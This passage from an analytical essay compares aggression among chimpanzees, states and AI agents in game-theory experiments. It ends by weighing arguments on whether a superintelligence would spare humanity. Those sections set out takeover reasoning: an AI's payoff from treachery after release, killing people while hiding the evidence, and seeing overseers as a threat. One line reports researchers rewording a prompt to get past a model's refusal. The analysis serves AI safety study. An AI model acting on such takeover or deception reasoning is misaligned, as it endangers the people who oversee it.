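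It also doesn't show who started the violence. Chimpanzees from different communities kill each other's infants, so some of the 21 killings may have followed earlier attacks by the neighbours. In that case the raids wouldn't count as aggression in the sense used here, although the raiders would have benefited from taking the land either way.

### Former companions

Two clusters in the Ngogo chimpanzee community began avoiding each other in 2015, and by 2018 they had become separate groups with separate territories, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). The Western group had 83 members and the Central group 107. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) reports that members of one group then made 24 attacks over seven years and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants in the other.

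The attackers came from the smaller group, which probably had fewer males too. *When grooming stalls*, a study of how chimpanzees communicate, observed 15 adolescent and adult males in the Western group and 27 in the Central group. Raiders only need to outnumber an animal they catch alone, so a larger group isn't safe if its members spread out to feed.

These chimpanzees met all of the theory's conditions for conditional tolerance, at least before the split. They recognised each other, met repeatedly and had cooperated for years. A photograph from before 2015 shows Central chimpanzees embracing Western ones as they prepare to face outsiders together. Aaron Sandel, who led the research on the split, says the new group identities are "overriding cooperative relationships that had existed for years". People in the Junior High Game also seemed to choose targets partly by group.

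Sandel's team can't say for certain what broke the old relationships. The change coincided with a shift in the male hierarchy and came a year after the deaths of several males who may have linked the two clusters. Genetic evidence suggests that such splits happen only about once every 500 years, so researchers have few to compare.

The only earlier report comes from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s. Males of one faction killed a female and all six males of the other within four years, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Others doubted that the case was natural, partly because researchers had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

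Unlike chimpanzees, their closest relatives, bonobos often spend long periods with members of other groups. Observers have no clear evidence among bonobos of the killings that occur among chimpanzees, although *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* documents an exception. Both species survive, but they live on opposite sides of the Congo River, so the tolerant species has never had to compete with the aggressive one.

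### Which states disappear

States, too, know their rivals individually and remember past attacks. They differ in strength far more than two crabs do, and they can also die. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) set out to study the rate and causes of state death systematically, which she says nobody in her field had done.

Many states have died, though the share depends on which states one counts. According to the publisher's page for her later book, *State Death*, nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Knowt's student notes on her article, *State Death in the International System*, list 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, or about a quarter, most of them violent. The notes are second-hand, but the two figures are compatible because the 202 states include the many formed after 1945, when violent deaths had almost stopped.

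Fazal found that *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* gives Poland, Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940 as examples. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer state and gain strength from it, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone.

Suppose both rivals get 0 if they leave the buffer state alone. If one seizes it, that rival gains 1 and the other loses 3, because it now has an enemy army on its border. If both invade and divide the country, each loses 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both have reason to invade. Tit for tat offers little protection, because retaliating in the next round can't undo the conquest. The buffer state's own conduct doesn't affect these payoffs, so it could be conquered or divided even if it were a perfect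 neighbour to both sides.

Fazal also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This doesn't show that strong states are tolerant, though it is surprising if they simply conquer weak ones. Weak states may survive because they have a protector or nothing worth taking, and a powerful state may die because it has powerful enemies. Anyone who looks only at the small states on a modern map will also overestimate how safe it is to be small, because the map leaves out those that lost their independence.

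Between 1815 and 1914, European powers came close to following the opportunist strategy. They didn't fight each other over colonial territory, but they refused to recognise the sovereignty of the people who lived there. A historian who studied only the powers' relations with each other would have seen restraint. Britain and Russia, for example, backed away from war over Panjdeh, on the Afghan frontier, in 1885, as did Britain and France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898.

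### How attackers fare

States that start wars don't always win them. Lindley and Schildkraut used the Correlates of War database, a standard record of wars since the early nineteenth century, to count how often the initiator won. It did so in 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. For the 47 wars since 1900 the figure was 43%, and for the 23 since 1945 it was 33%. Subtracting the later wars from the earlier totals gives separate rates for each period:

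| Period | Large wars between states | Won by the initiator |
|---|---|---|
| **1815–1899** | 32 | about 72% |
| **1900–1944** | 24 | a little over 50% |
| **1945–1991** | 23 | 33% |

The decline is steep, but 23 wars is a small sample. If each war were an independent trial, the last result would be compatible with an underlying success rate from about 20% to 55%. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they interpret the losses as evidence of miscalculation.

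These figures probably understate how well aggression works, because they include only threats that ended in war. When a weak state gives in to a demand, as the rowers did at the fishing ground, the aggressor succeeds without a war and the figures leave it out. War is more likely to break out when the defender thinks it has a chance. The list also doesn't show what a victory was worth, and a state that starts a war and wins can still end up poorer than if it hadn't fought.

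Another problem with using initiators as a measure of aggression is that some states strike first because they expect an attack, as in Fearon's example of the gunslingers. A count of who fired first can't separate these states from those that wanted a neighbour's land.

### Conquest after 1945

According to Fazal, violent state death almost stopped after 1945. This is the best evidence that strong states can leave weak ones in existence for a long time, though strong states still attacked weak ones. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) classifies the occupations that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths. The borders didn't change because the United States wanted to topple the governments rather than annex the land.

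Smaller conquests also continued. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, the political scientist Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* uses data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, an average of about 1.6 a year. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) likewise found that attempts to conquer parts of states, unlike attempts to conquer whole states, remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised.

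In a *fait accompli*, a state takes land first and leaves the victim to decide whether to fight for it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports an earlier count by Altman of 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016. The war model explains why this works. If fighting would do the victim 5 units of harm and the stolen ground is worth 4, the victim does better to let the ground go, even if it is certain to win. An attacker that keeps each seizure small can therefore avoid retaliation even from a rival that would fight if its survival were at stake.

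In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that actors seize territory more often to be seen taking it than for its material worth or the ethnicity of its inhabitants, neither of which explains most of these seizures. The seizures often stem from the career incentives of military officers. A model that treats a state as one agent weighing gains against losses leaves out these incentives, since an officer may earn a promotion from a seizure that leaves the country worse off.

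The reason whole states stopped disappearing is harder to establish. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted and enforced. But nuclear weapons also arrived in 1945, along with the United Nations and a new set of alliances, so the effect of any one of them is hard to separate from the rest. Luck may also have played a part, because very large wars are so rare that several decades could pass without one even if the risk had never changed.

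If outside enforcement was the main reason weak states survived so long, their survival doesn't show that their neighbours had reasons of their own to spare them. Outsiders can also undermine restraint between rivals. Akçay and colleagues recall an example from one of Axelrod's books, in which soldiers in opposing trenches in the First World War defied orders by deliberately avoiding killing each other, and their commanders worked to break up the truces. Fazal warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shift. This could happen without the small states becoming weaker or behaving worse.

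## Tournaments and simulations with AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents can rerun a simulated society as often as their budget allows, change one rule and read every move. Nobody can rerun the years after 1945 without nuclear weapons to find out why states stopped disappearing. Some researchers use *reinforcement learners*, programs that learn from their own rewards, as Foley and colleagues' agents did. Others use *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about game theory.

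### Rank without strength

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six identical learners to play Chicken. In each episode the six split into random pairs, and each pair played one round. An agent saw nothing except its opponent's identity number. The payoffs to the agent named at the left were:

| | Rival plays Hawk | Rival plays Dove |
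|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **Dove** | −2 | 0 |

If the learners couldn't tell each other apart, the stable mixture would be 38% hawks, and each agent would lose an average of 0.77 a round. But the agents had identity numbers, and in each pair one came to fight nearly always while the other yielded. An agent that dominated all five others earned about 5 a round, and one that yielded to all five lost about 2. The agents were equally strong, so power here was only a settled expectation about who would back down.

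Across 300 groups, the team found 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random rankings would include about 245 different ones, so chance apparently determined each agent's rank. But chance didn't determine the outcome for each pair independently, because about 98% of the groups would then have contained a cycle. A learner that did well against one opponent probably became bolder against the rest, much like the winner effect that Kura and colleagues built into their model.

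Ranks also persisted after agents were replaced. When the team put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers tended to rank among themselves in the same order as the agents they replaced. At the median, 80% of pairs matched the old order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A newcomer given a low-ranking agent's number tended to rank low too, however it might have ranked in a fresh group.

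Scrambling some of the identity numbers weakened the hierarchies, so recognition, which conditional tolerance needs, can also support dominance. But the set-up favoured dominance. A hawk and a dove earned 3 between them, while two doves sharing peacefully earned nothing. The agents also couldn't see an opponent's last move, so they could retaliate only by slowly changing their habits towards that opponent.

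Rachum and colleagues measured aggressiveness by how often an agent chose the action that reduced its rival's reward. They adapted this measure from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues' *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), a study of aggression under scarcity.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with *Q-learning* algorithms, which remember recent moves and estimate how much each action is worth after them. Both played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under twelve combinations of patience and reward for cooperating. People cooperated more in all twelve, and significantly more in eight. The algorithms cooperated more than people only when they tried random moves more often and both patience and the reward were very high.

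Both people and algorithms used tit for tat, but the algorithms hardly ever used grim trigger. Some algorithms learned an undocumented strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each keeps defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. When the algorithms changed partners within larger groups, that strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. The way experimenters pair learners can therefore affect whether they become conditionally tolerant.

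### Aggression on request

Language models can follow instructions about how aggressive to be. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One prompt described the game. Another also told the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. A third presented a story, such as a trade negotiation, and revealed the game only after the model had chosen a general approach.

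Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of prompt and disposition, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers sharing their findings. The team changed the setting to commercial engineering, which solved the problem.

The aggressive strategies typically opened by defecting. The cooperative and neutral ones usually opened by cooperating and then played something close to tit for tat, so both were forms of conditional tolerance. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies averaged the following points per round:

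| | Aggressive partner | Cooperative partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

The aggressor outscores a cooperative partner but earns much less than two cooperative strategies earn together. Claude's aggressive strategies were less effective, earning 1.42 against cooperative ones, which earned 1.41. They gave up the benefits of cooperation and gained almost no advantage over their partners.

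Willis and colleagues then took a population of twelve agents and repeatedly replaced a random one with a copy of another, copying successful agents more often. They continued until only one disposition remained. In some runs, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. The table shows how often the aggressive disposition took over, out of 100 runs for each entry.

| Model and prompt | One third aggressive at start | Same, with errors | Two thirds aggressive at start | Same, with errors |
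|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o, plain** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **ChatGPT-4o, self-criticism** | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| **ChatGPT-4o, story** | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism** | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story** | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

If disposition made no difference, aggression would take over in about 33% of runs from the first starting point and 67% from the second. Without errors, aggression nearly always took over less often than that. The exception was ChatGPT-4o with the plain prompt and an aggressive majority, where aggression did about as well as chance. This is because all three dispositions would average about 1.94 points a round at that starting point. With a few more aggressors, aggression would score highest.

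Self-criticism made ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies more effective, raising their earnings against cooperative partners from 2.09 to 2.57. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But the strategies improved mostly by becoming less aggressive, and their partners' earnings rose even more, from 1.55 to 2.53.

Errors generally helped aggression, and Willis and colleagues suggest that they hide it because a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. But errors also narrowed the differences in payoffs, which leaves more to luck. With ChatGPT-4o's story prompt, for example, two cooperative strategies each earned 0.53 more than an aggressor earned against a cooperative one, and errors cut this gap to 0.21. Most results with errors and an aggressive majority are close to 60%, not far below the 67% that luck alone would give.

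### Long and short futures

A model can also choose each move during the game. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven such tournaments. Six started with ten hand-written strategies and two language models, with two copies of each. After each of the first four phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The models received the payoffs, the history of the current match and the chance that it would end after each round.

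These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in the three main tournaments with the newer models:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Gemini copies in last phase | GPT copies in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

With these payoffs, even the threat of permanent defection deters an attack only if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. In the shortest games it was 0.25, so defecting made sense. Gemini switched to defection, while GPT kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. Only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection, survived. Aggression outlasted tolerance here, but almost all the remaining agents were defecting and earning about 1 point a round, a third of what each player earns when both cooperate.

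When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the number of copies of each strategy never changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest this is a balance point between cooperation and exploitation, but rounding may be a simpler explanation. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third copy and about 13% below average to lose one, so the counts could stay fixed even if some strategies consistently scored higher than others.

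The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and left out most of the hand-written strategies. Claude cooperated again 63% of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT with three. Claude was more forgiving than GPT and still did better, so forgiveness alone can't explain GPT's decline. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be luck.

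### Strategy, memory or wording

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than repeating what they had read, because the random match lengths and the contests between language models were unlike anything in the older literature. The models explained every move before making it. In a sample from the shortest games, Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT in 3 of 10.

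This shows that the models didn't simply copy a list of moves. But a model could have memorised the principle that short games favour defection and applied it to the number in the prompt. That would still be a kind of reasoning, but it might fail in a conflict that doesn't look like a textbook game. Willis and colleagues found that models produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies even when a story hid the game, so leaving out the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't stop models from using what they learned about it in training.

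Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, went further by calling the moves "action_a" and "action_b". They tested three smaller models that anyone can download, with six copies of the same model in each tournament. In one version, every agent played for itself. In the other two, the agents formed two teams of three and played either only against the other team or against everyone. The table shows how often they cooperated.

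| | No teams | Teams, playing outsiders only | Teams, playing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi-4 Reasoning** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

These rates are far below those in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer games. The neutral labels may be one reason, and the different goal may be another. Payne and Alloui-Cros told models to maximise their total score, while Tonini and Galke told agents without teams to get the *highest* score. An agent that wants to finish first has a reason to hold its partners back, as the two ways of ranking Axelrod's programs showed. The models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change.

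Tonini and Galke conclude that rivalry between teams, combined with repeated play, makes some models more cooperative. They trace most of the increase to matches between teammates, where the payoffs could explain it and make it less surprising. Two cooperating teammates earn their team 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that cares about its team's score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. The result is weak evidence about whether the models would spare an outsider who behaved well.

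Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they didn't yet know whom they were playing. Two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating at first could be a reasonable gamble. Tonini and Galke didn't compare final scores, partly because agents could leave a match early and so played different numbers of rounds. So their experiment can't show which behaviour would have lasted.

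All the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. Even a single version change could alter the results. In the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 47% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77%. The finding that Gemini is ruthless and OpenAI's models are trusting may therefore apply only to the versions tested. Willis and colleagues published their code so that developers could repeat the test on new models.

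### Robbery and submission

None of these language-model experiments gave any agent a lasting advantage over another, but *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did. It simulates a society of nine agents run by GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which power is the ability to win fights. Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. It can farm, trade, give things away or rob another agent. The victim of a robbery can submit or resist, and if it resists, the stronger agent is more likely to win.

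Submission is permanent. The robber may take what it likes from a subordinate and should protect the subordinate from others in return. If the robber later submits to another agent, its subordinates come with it. In each of the four runs with the standard settings, all the other agents eventually submitted, directly or indirectly, to a single agent. Dai and colleagues compare this with the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by accepting an absolute ruler. They report that the agents first fought freely and later traded peacefully.

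However, the rules explain much of this result. Each submission permanently reduces the number of independent agents by one, so eight submissions leave one ruler. This will happen eventually as long as independent agents keep robbing each other and victims sometimes submit. The prompts also described a desire for peace and the protection that submission would bring.

Differences in strength were too small to explain the result by themselves. An agent's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its strength minus its opponent's. Strengths had a mean of about 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so in a typical group of nine the strongest agent would beat the weakest only about 64% of the time. In the contest for the fishing ground, rowers with a 36% chance of winning could still protect an equal share by threatening to fight.

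Subordinates under such a ruler can't refuse when their superior robs them, however well they have behaved, so this peace isn't conditional tolerance either. They are closer to the subjects of Olson's stationary bandit. An experiment on whether tolerance lasts among unequal language models would have to let subordinates leave or rebel, and compare small differences in strength with overwhelming ones.

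### Inferring a partner's motives

Tit for tat responds to what a partner just did, without asking why. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), built an agent that does ask. Their *Bayesian Reciprocator* tries to work out whether its partner is selfish, helps everyone or is another Bayesian Reciprocator. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

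**own payoff + *B* × partner's payoff,**

where *B* is its estimate of the probability that the partner is of its own kind.

Suppose a Bayesian Reciprocator can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 3. It does so if 3*B* > 1, or *B* > 1/3. It starts with *B* = 0.5, so it gives. Suppose it also thinks the other two types are equally likely, and agents do the wrong thing by accident about 1% of the time. If the partner then refuses to give, without having been provoked, *B* falls to about 0.02 and cooperation stops. If the partner gives, *B* rises to about 0.66. *B* can't go much higher yet, because an agent that helps everyone would have given too.

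If the Bayesian Reciprocator had refused first, it would interpret its partner's refusal differently, because another Bayesian Reciprocator might well refuse in response. It can therefore tell retaliation from an unprovoked attack, which conditional tolerance requires. Tit for tat copies both kinds of defection, so one accident can make two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other.

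Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let the Bayesian Reciprocator compete with selfish and unconditionally helpful agents in games whose costs, benefits and options changed every time. It became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, it outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it also beat tit for tat, an extortionate strategy and several more forgiving ones under most conditions. The simpler cooperative strategies broke down when errors exceeded 10%.

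It also worked when agents met only once but could watch each other. However, selfish agents won when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions they saw. Each agent assumes everyone saw the same thing, so a misperception leaves agents with different opinions of the same partner without knowing it. They can then mistake a justified refusal for an attack.

The agent had an important advantage because it knew in advance which types it might meet. Those types didn't include a patient aggressor that imitates a reciprocator until it is strong enough to attack. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the agent's behaviour without actually cooperating, but that doesn't protect a partner who won't survive the first defection.

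Better recognition can also help a strategy exploit its partners. One of the hand-written strategies in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments also infers what kind of partner it faces, but then plays whatever earns it the most, so it defects against a partner it expects to cooperate whatever happens. In the 10% tournament with newer models, it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other strategy. The Bayesian Reciprocator, too, stops valuing a partner's payoff once it is sure that the partner helps everyone, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators exploited the unconditional ones.

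Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave no agent a lasting advantage, but their formula suggests what would happen if one agent were stronger. In Colnaghi and colleagues' donation game with α = 0.5, helping takes 0.4 from the helper's payoff and adds 1.5 to a weak recipient's or 0.5 to a strong one's. A strong Bayesian Reciprocator would help a weak one if its *B* was above 0.27, while the weak one would need a *B* above 0.8 to help in return. With the starting beliefs used above, gifts alone would raise the weak agent's *B* only to about 0.67, too low for it to help, because it couldn't rule out that the strong agent helps everyone. The strong agent would infer why its partner gave nothing back and keep giving.

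The weak would benefit greatly from this, but the strong agent would lose 0.4 each time it helped, while a selfish one in its place would lose nothing. Selection would therefore remove tolerant agents from the strong role, unless the weak could watch the strong agent refuse to help a selfish agent and so learn what kind of agent the strong one was.

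## The argument that a powerful AI would spare weaker rivals

The rowers have been safest when they could hurt the trawler crew, when the crew gained from having them around, or when somebody else would punish an attack on them. People may one day face a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything. If they could neither hurt it nor offer it anything, only a third party could protect them. Several writers have argued that an agent stronger than the AI could do this, even if nobody knows whether such an agent exists.

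Their argument has four premises:

- A stronger agent may already exist, or may appear later.
- That agent could learn how the AI treated those weaker than itself.
- It would treat the AI accordingly.
- Sparing the weak costs the AI less than the risk it avoids.

Darklight, who developed POWER, gives a long version of this argument in *Why there is hope for an alignment solution*, in which an AI treats people well as a signal to whoever may be watching. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that the book *Superintelligence* later called it "anthropic capture". In *Karma tests in logical counterfactual simulations*, strong agents simulate weaker ones and are less generous to any that treat the weak harshly. The strong agents don't punish too severely, because they may be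 in a test themselves.

### A tiny cost and a doubtful risk

Let *q* be the chance that a stronger agent exists, finds out and punishes the AI for harming people. If the punishment would cost the AI *L* and sparing people costs it *k*, it should spare them when

***qL* > *k*.**

If people keep the Earth and the AI takes everything else, *k* is tiny. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers a larger gift, a star system, and estimates it at about one part in 4 × 10²² of what an AI could reach. Even if *q* were one in a billion, the risk of losing everything would outweigh the loss of that share.

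This makes the argument suspiciously easy, because by the same arithmetic the AI should kill everyone if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that a stronger agent wanted that. So *q* has to be the amount by which the chance of punishment for harming people exceeds the chance of punishment for sparing them. Soares asks why a simulator would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than, say, for being good at achieving its own goals. The argument therefore depends more on what a stronger agent would want than on whether one exists.

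Sparing people may also be much riskier for an AI that has not yet secured its position, because they might still switch it off or build a rival. One commenter on Soares's essay thinks it somewhat likely that an AI would devote at least a millionth to a trillionth of its resources to people, but warns that it might still kill huge numbers of them in a conflict or while rushing to get ahead of other AIs.

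### Whether anyone is watching

Darklight suggests three kinds of stronger agent: advanced aliens, time travellers and the operators of a simulation that contains our world. If each had a 50% chance of existing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one existing would be 87.5%. The 50% figures are only for illustration. At 5% each, the chance would be about 14%.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) makes a more careful case that stronger agents probably exist. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of physics also imply many universes, and we may be living in a simulation. But Bostrom acknowledges that there may be regions none of these agents can physically reach. An agent that can never get here isn't a threat in the ordinary sense.

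He argues that such an agent might still influence the AI indirectly. It could predict what the AI does, then use that prediction to decide how to treat something else the AI cares about in a place the agent does control. This works only if the AI cares about distant places and believes the agent can predict it accurately.

If stronger agents are nearby, there must be a reason we see no sign of them. Darklight compares them to the Allies in the Second World War, who broke the German Enigma code but limited their use of what they learned so that the Germans wouldn't notice. That is possible, but then seeing no sign of stronger agents could never count against the theory, so an AI would have little to learn from looking.

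An AI might also try to hide what it had done. Soares suggests that it could kill everyone and keep scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens willing to buy them. Darklight answers that light leaving the Earth carries a record of its history, so the AI couldn't kill people now and recreate them later to look benevolent. But the record would be hard to read. To make out something a kilometre wide from 100 light years away, an observer would need a telescope, or an array of them, about 600,000 kilometres across, which is more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Even that wouldn't show who released a virus, although anyone running the world as a simulation could see it directly.

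### Whether a stronger agent would care

Darklight cites tit for tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments as evidence that a stronger agent would cooperate, and expects this result to hold anywhere in the universe. But the programs in those tournaments were equally strong, and none could eliminate another. Darklight concedes that an agent able to destroy its rival in one strike is no longer in a repeated game and does better to defect. People would therefore need a third party like the Avengers in POWER.

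Suppose every agent meets a weaker one first and later has a chance *s* of meeting a stronger one. An agent gains 1 by exploiting the weaker agent and loses 10 if the stronger one exploits it. If a share *r* of stronger agents follow the rule of sparing only those who spared others, and the rest exploit everyone, an agent does better by sparing the weaker one when 10*sr* > 1. With *s* at one half, more than a fifth of the stronger agents must follow the rule. Each agent then has reason to keep following it if all the others do, but universal exploitation is just as stable, because no agent has a reason to start sparing others when none of the stronger agents follow the rule.

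The rule also needs lasting doubt about who is strongest. An agent that knew it had no superior could exploit anyone. If the second strongest agent knew this too, its good behaviour would gain it nothing, and the same reasoning would apply to each weaker agent in turn, just as players in a repeated game defect from the start when they know which round is the last. Bostrom similarly argues that some of people's selfish reasons for respecting the norms of stronger agents may depend on kinds of uncertainty that disappear as people learn more. An AI that grows more capable and finds no stronger agent may lose its reason for restraint in the same way.

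Even a cooperative superior agent might not care about humans in particular. Bostrom thinks that insisting on human welfare above everything else might violate cooperative norms. A commenter on Darklight's essay wondered whether a superior agent might intend humanity to go extinct like the dinosaurs.

Sparing people is also a weak signal of trustworthiness if an AI gives up almost nothing by doing it, because a treacherous AI will then do it too. Suppose half of all AIs are trustworthy, and that 99% of the trustworthy ones and 80% of the treacherous ones spare people. An observer who sees an AI spare people should then raise its estimate that the AI is trustworthy only from 50% to 55%. If the AI kills them, the estimate should fall to about 5%. A cautious AI might spare people to avoid giving such strong evidence against itself.

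### Soares's reply

Some people expect a superintelligence to be generous because of *decision theory*, the study of how agents should choose. Under some of its theories, an agent should consider that others may predict its choice. Two agents that reason this way and understand each other can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because each knows that if it defected, the other would have foreseen this and defected too.

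Soares argues that such an agent, like Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, cooperates only with partners whose choice depends on its own. People who build a powerful AI but cannot tell what it will do later are, in effect, unconditional cooperators. They have already given it everything it needs, so it gains nothing by cooperating in return.

Suppose the AI is still locked up, and people offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe. They release an honest AI with probability *h* and a treacherous one with probability *t*. Once released, an honest AI keeps half of everything and a treacherous one keeps it all. The AI can therefore expect to gain more from honesty only if *h*/2 > *t*, which means people must be more than twice as likely to release the honest AI. If people can't tell the two apart, the AI can expect to gain twice as much from treachery.

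People need less insight into an AI's honesty if they ask it for less. If they ask for a millionth of the universe, the AI gains from honesty as soon as they are slightly more than a millionth more likely to release an honest AI. Soares disagrees that people could therefore secure even a star system, because that depends on whether they can detect treachery in this particular AI. Once free, it could study the people who released it, using the resources of a star if necessary, and become almost certain that they had never looked in the right place for signs of treachery.

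He adds that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to hold it to a bargain could probably build a friendly AI instead. This seems right for bargains over most of the universe, but it leaves open whether a third party might trade with the AI for a much smaller gift.

### Payment from people who succeeded

Matolcsi proposes such a third party. People in some possible worlds might build an AI that shares their aims and then settle a large part of the universe. They could then run many simulations of societies about to build their first superintelligence. These simulations would be convincing enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over the world.

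The simulators give the simulated AI ten real planets if it spares its people and changes its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms them, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before making the change, the most it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that really has taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations.

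Let *p* be the chance the AI assigns to being in a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and gives up one with probability 1 − *p*. If it values each planet equally, it should spare them when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11.

Running more simulations raises *p*, but the successful civilisation has to pay in each one. If there are *F* failed worlds for every successful one, and each successful civilisation runs *N* simulations and pays *R* planets in each, the offer works when

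***NR* > *F*.**

If people succeed in one world out of ten, each successful civilisation has to give up more than nine planets. If they succeed in one out of a thousand, it has to give up more than 999, which is still trivial for a civilisation that owns galaxies.

According to Matolcsi, Soares objects that success may be far rarer than this. People may give themselves a 20% chance only because they don't know the outcome, even though nearly all the worlds that branch off from the present end the same way. If success took another 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors could trade away everything they owned and barely secure one star for the losers. Matolcsi doubts the odds are so bad and argues for counting the worlds that branched off 200 years ago, which would differ much more from each other.

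Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what an unknown AI wants. Matolcsi replies that they would see what the simulated AI wants and reward it with that. He also answers the objection that the survivors would rather use the planets for themselves. He says a small minority could provide the reward, and he promises to contribute.

The proposal also addresses the problem of fading doubt, because the AI has to bind itself before it is clever enough to know whether anyone is above it. This may be the proposal's weakest point, since it requires an AI that can conquer the world and reliably rewrite its own mind but cannot recognise a simulation. The AI must also act on this reasoning early, possibly in the middle of a fight. In the discussion under his essay, Soares allows that survivors might secure the losers an asteroid through trade in many worlds, but calls the prospect "pretty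 dicey".

Even if every step of the argument holds, people would be left with only a small part of the universe. The AI would seize the rest and spare them because it expected something in return.

### Thompson's economic model

A less exotic argument is that people will remain useful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and therefore wants zinc, which it can buy or steal from the people who own it. He then takes away people's protections in this scenario one by one.

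He begins with a government that can impose *sanctions*, such as fines or cuts to the AI's electricity. The AI moves first, and people then decide whether to punish it. They will punish a theft only if it hurts them more than imposing the sanction would, so the AI buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals it otherwise. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could therefore take a little at a time, much as states seize small areas that aren't worth a war.

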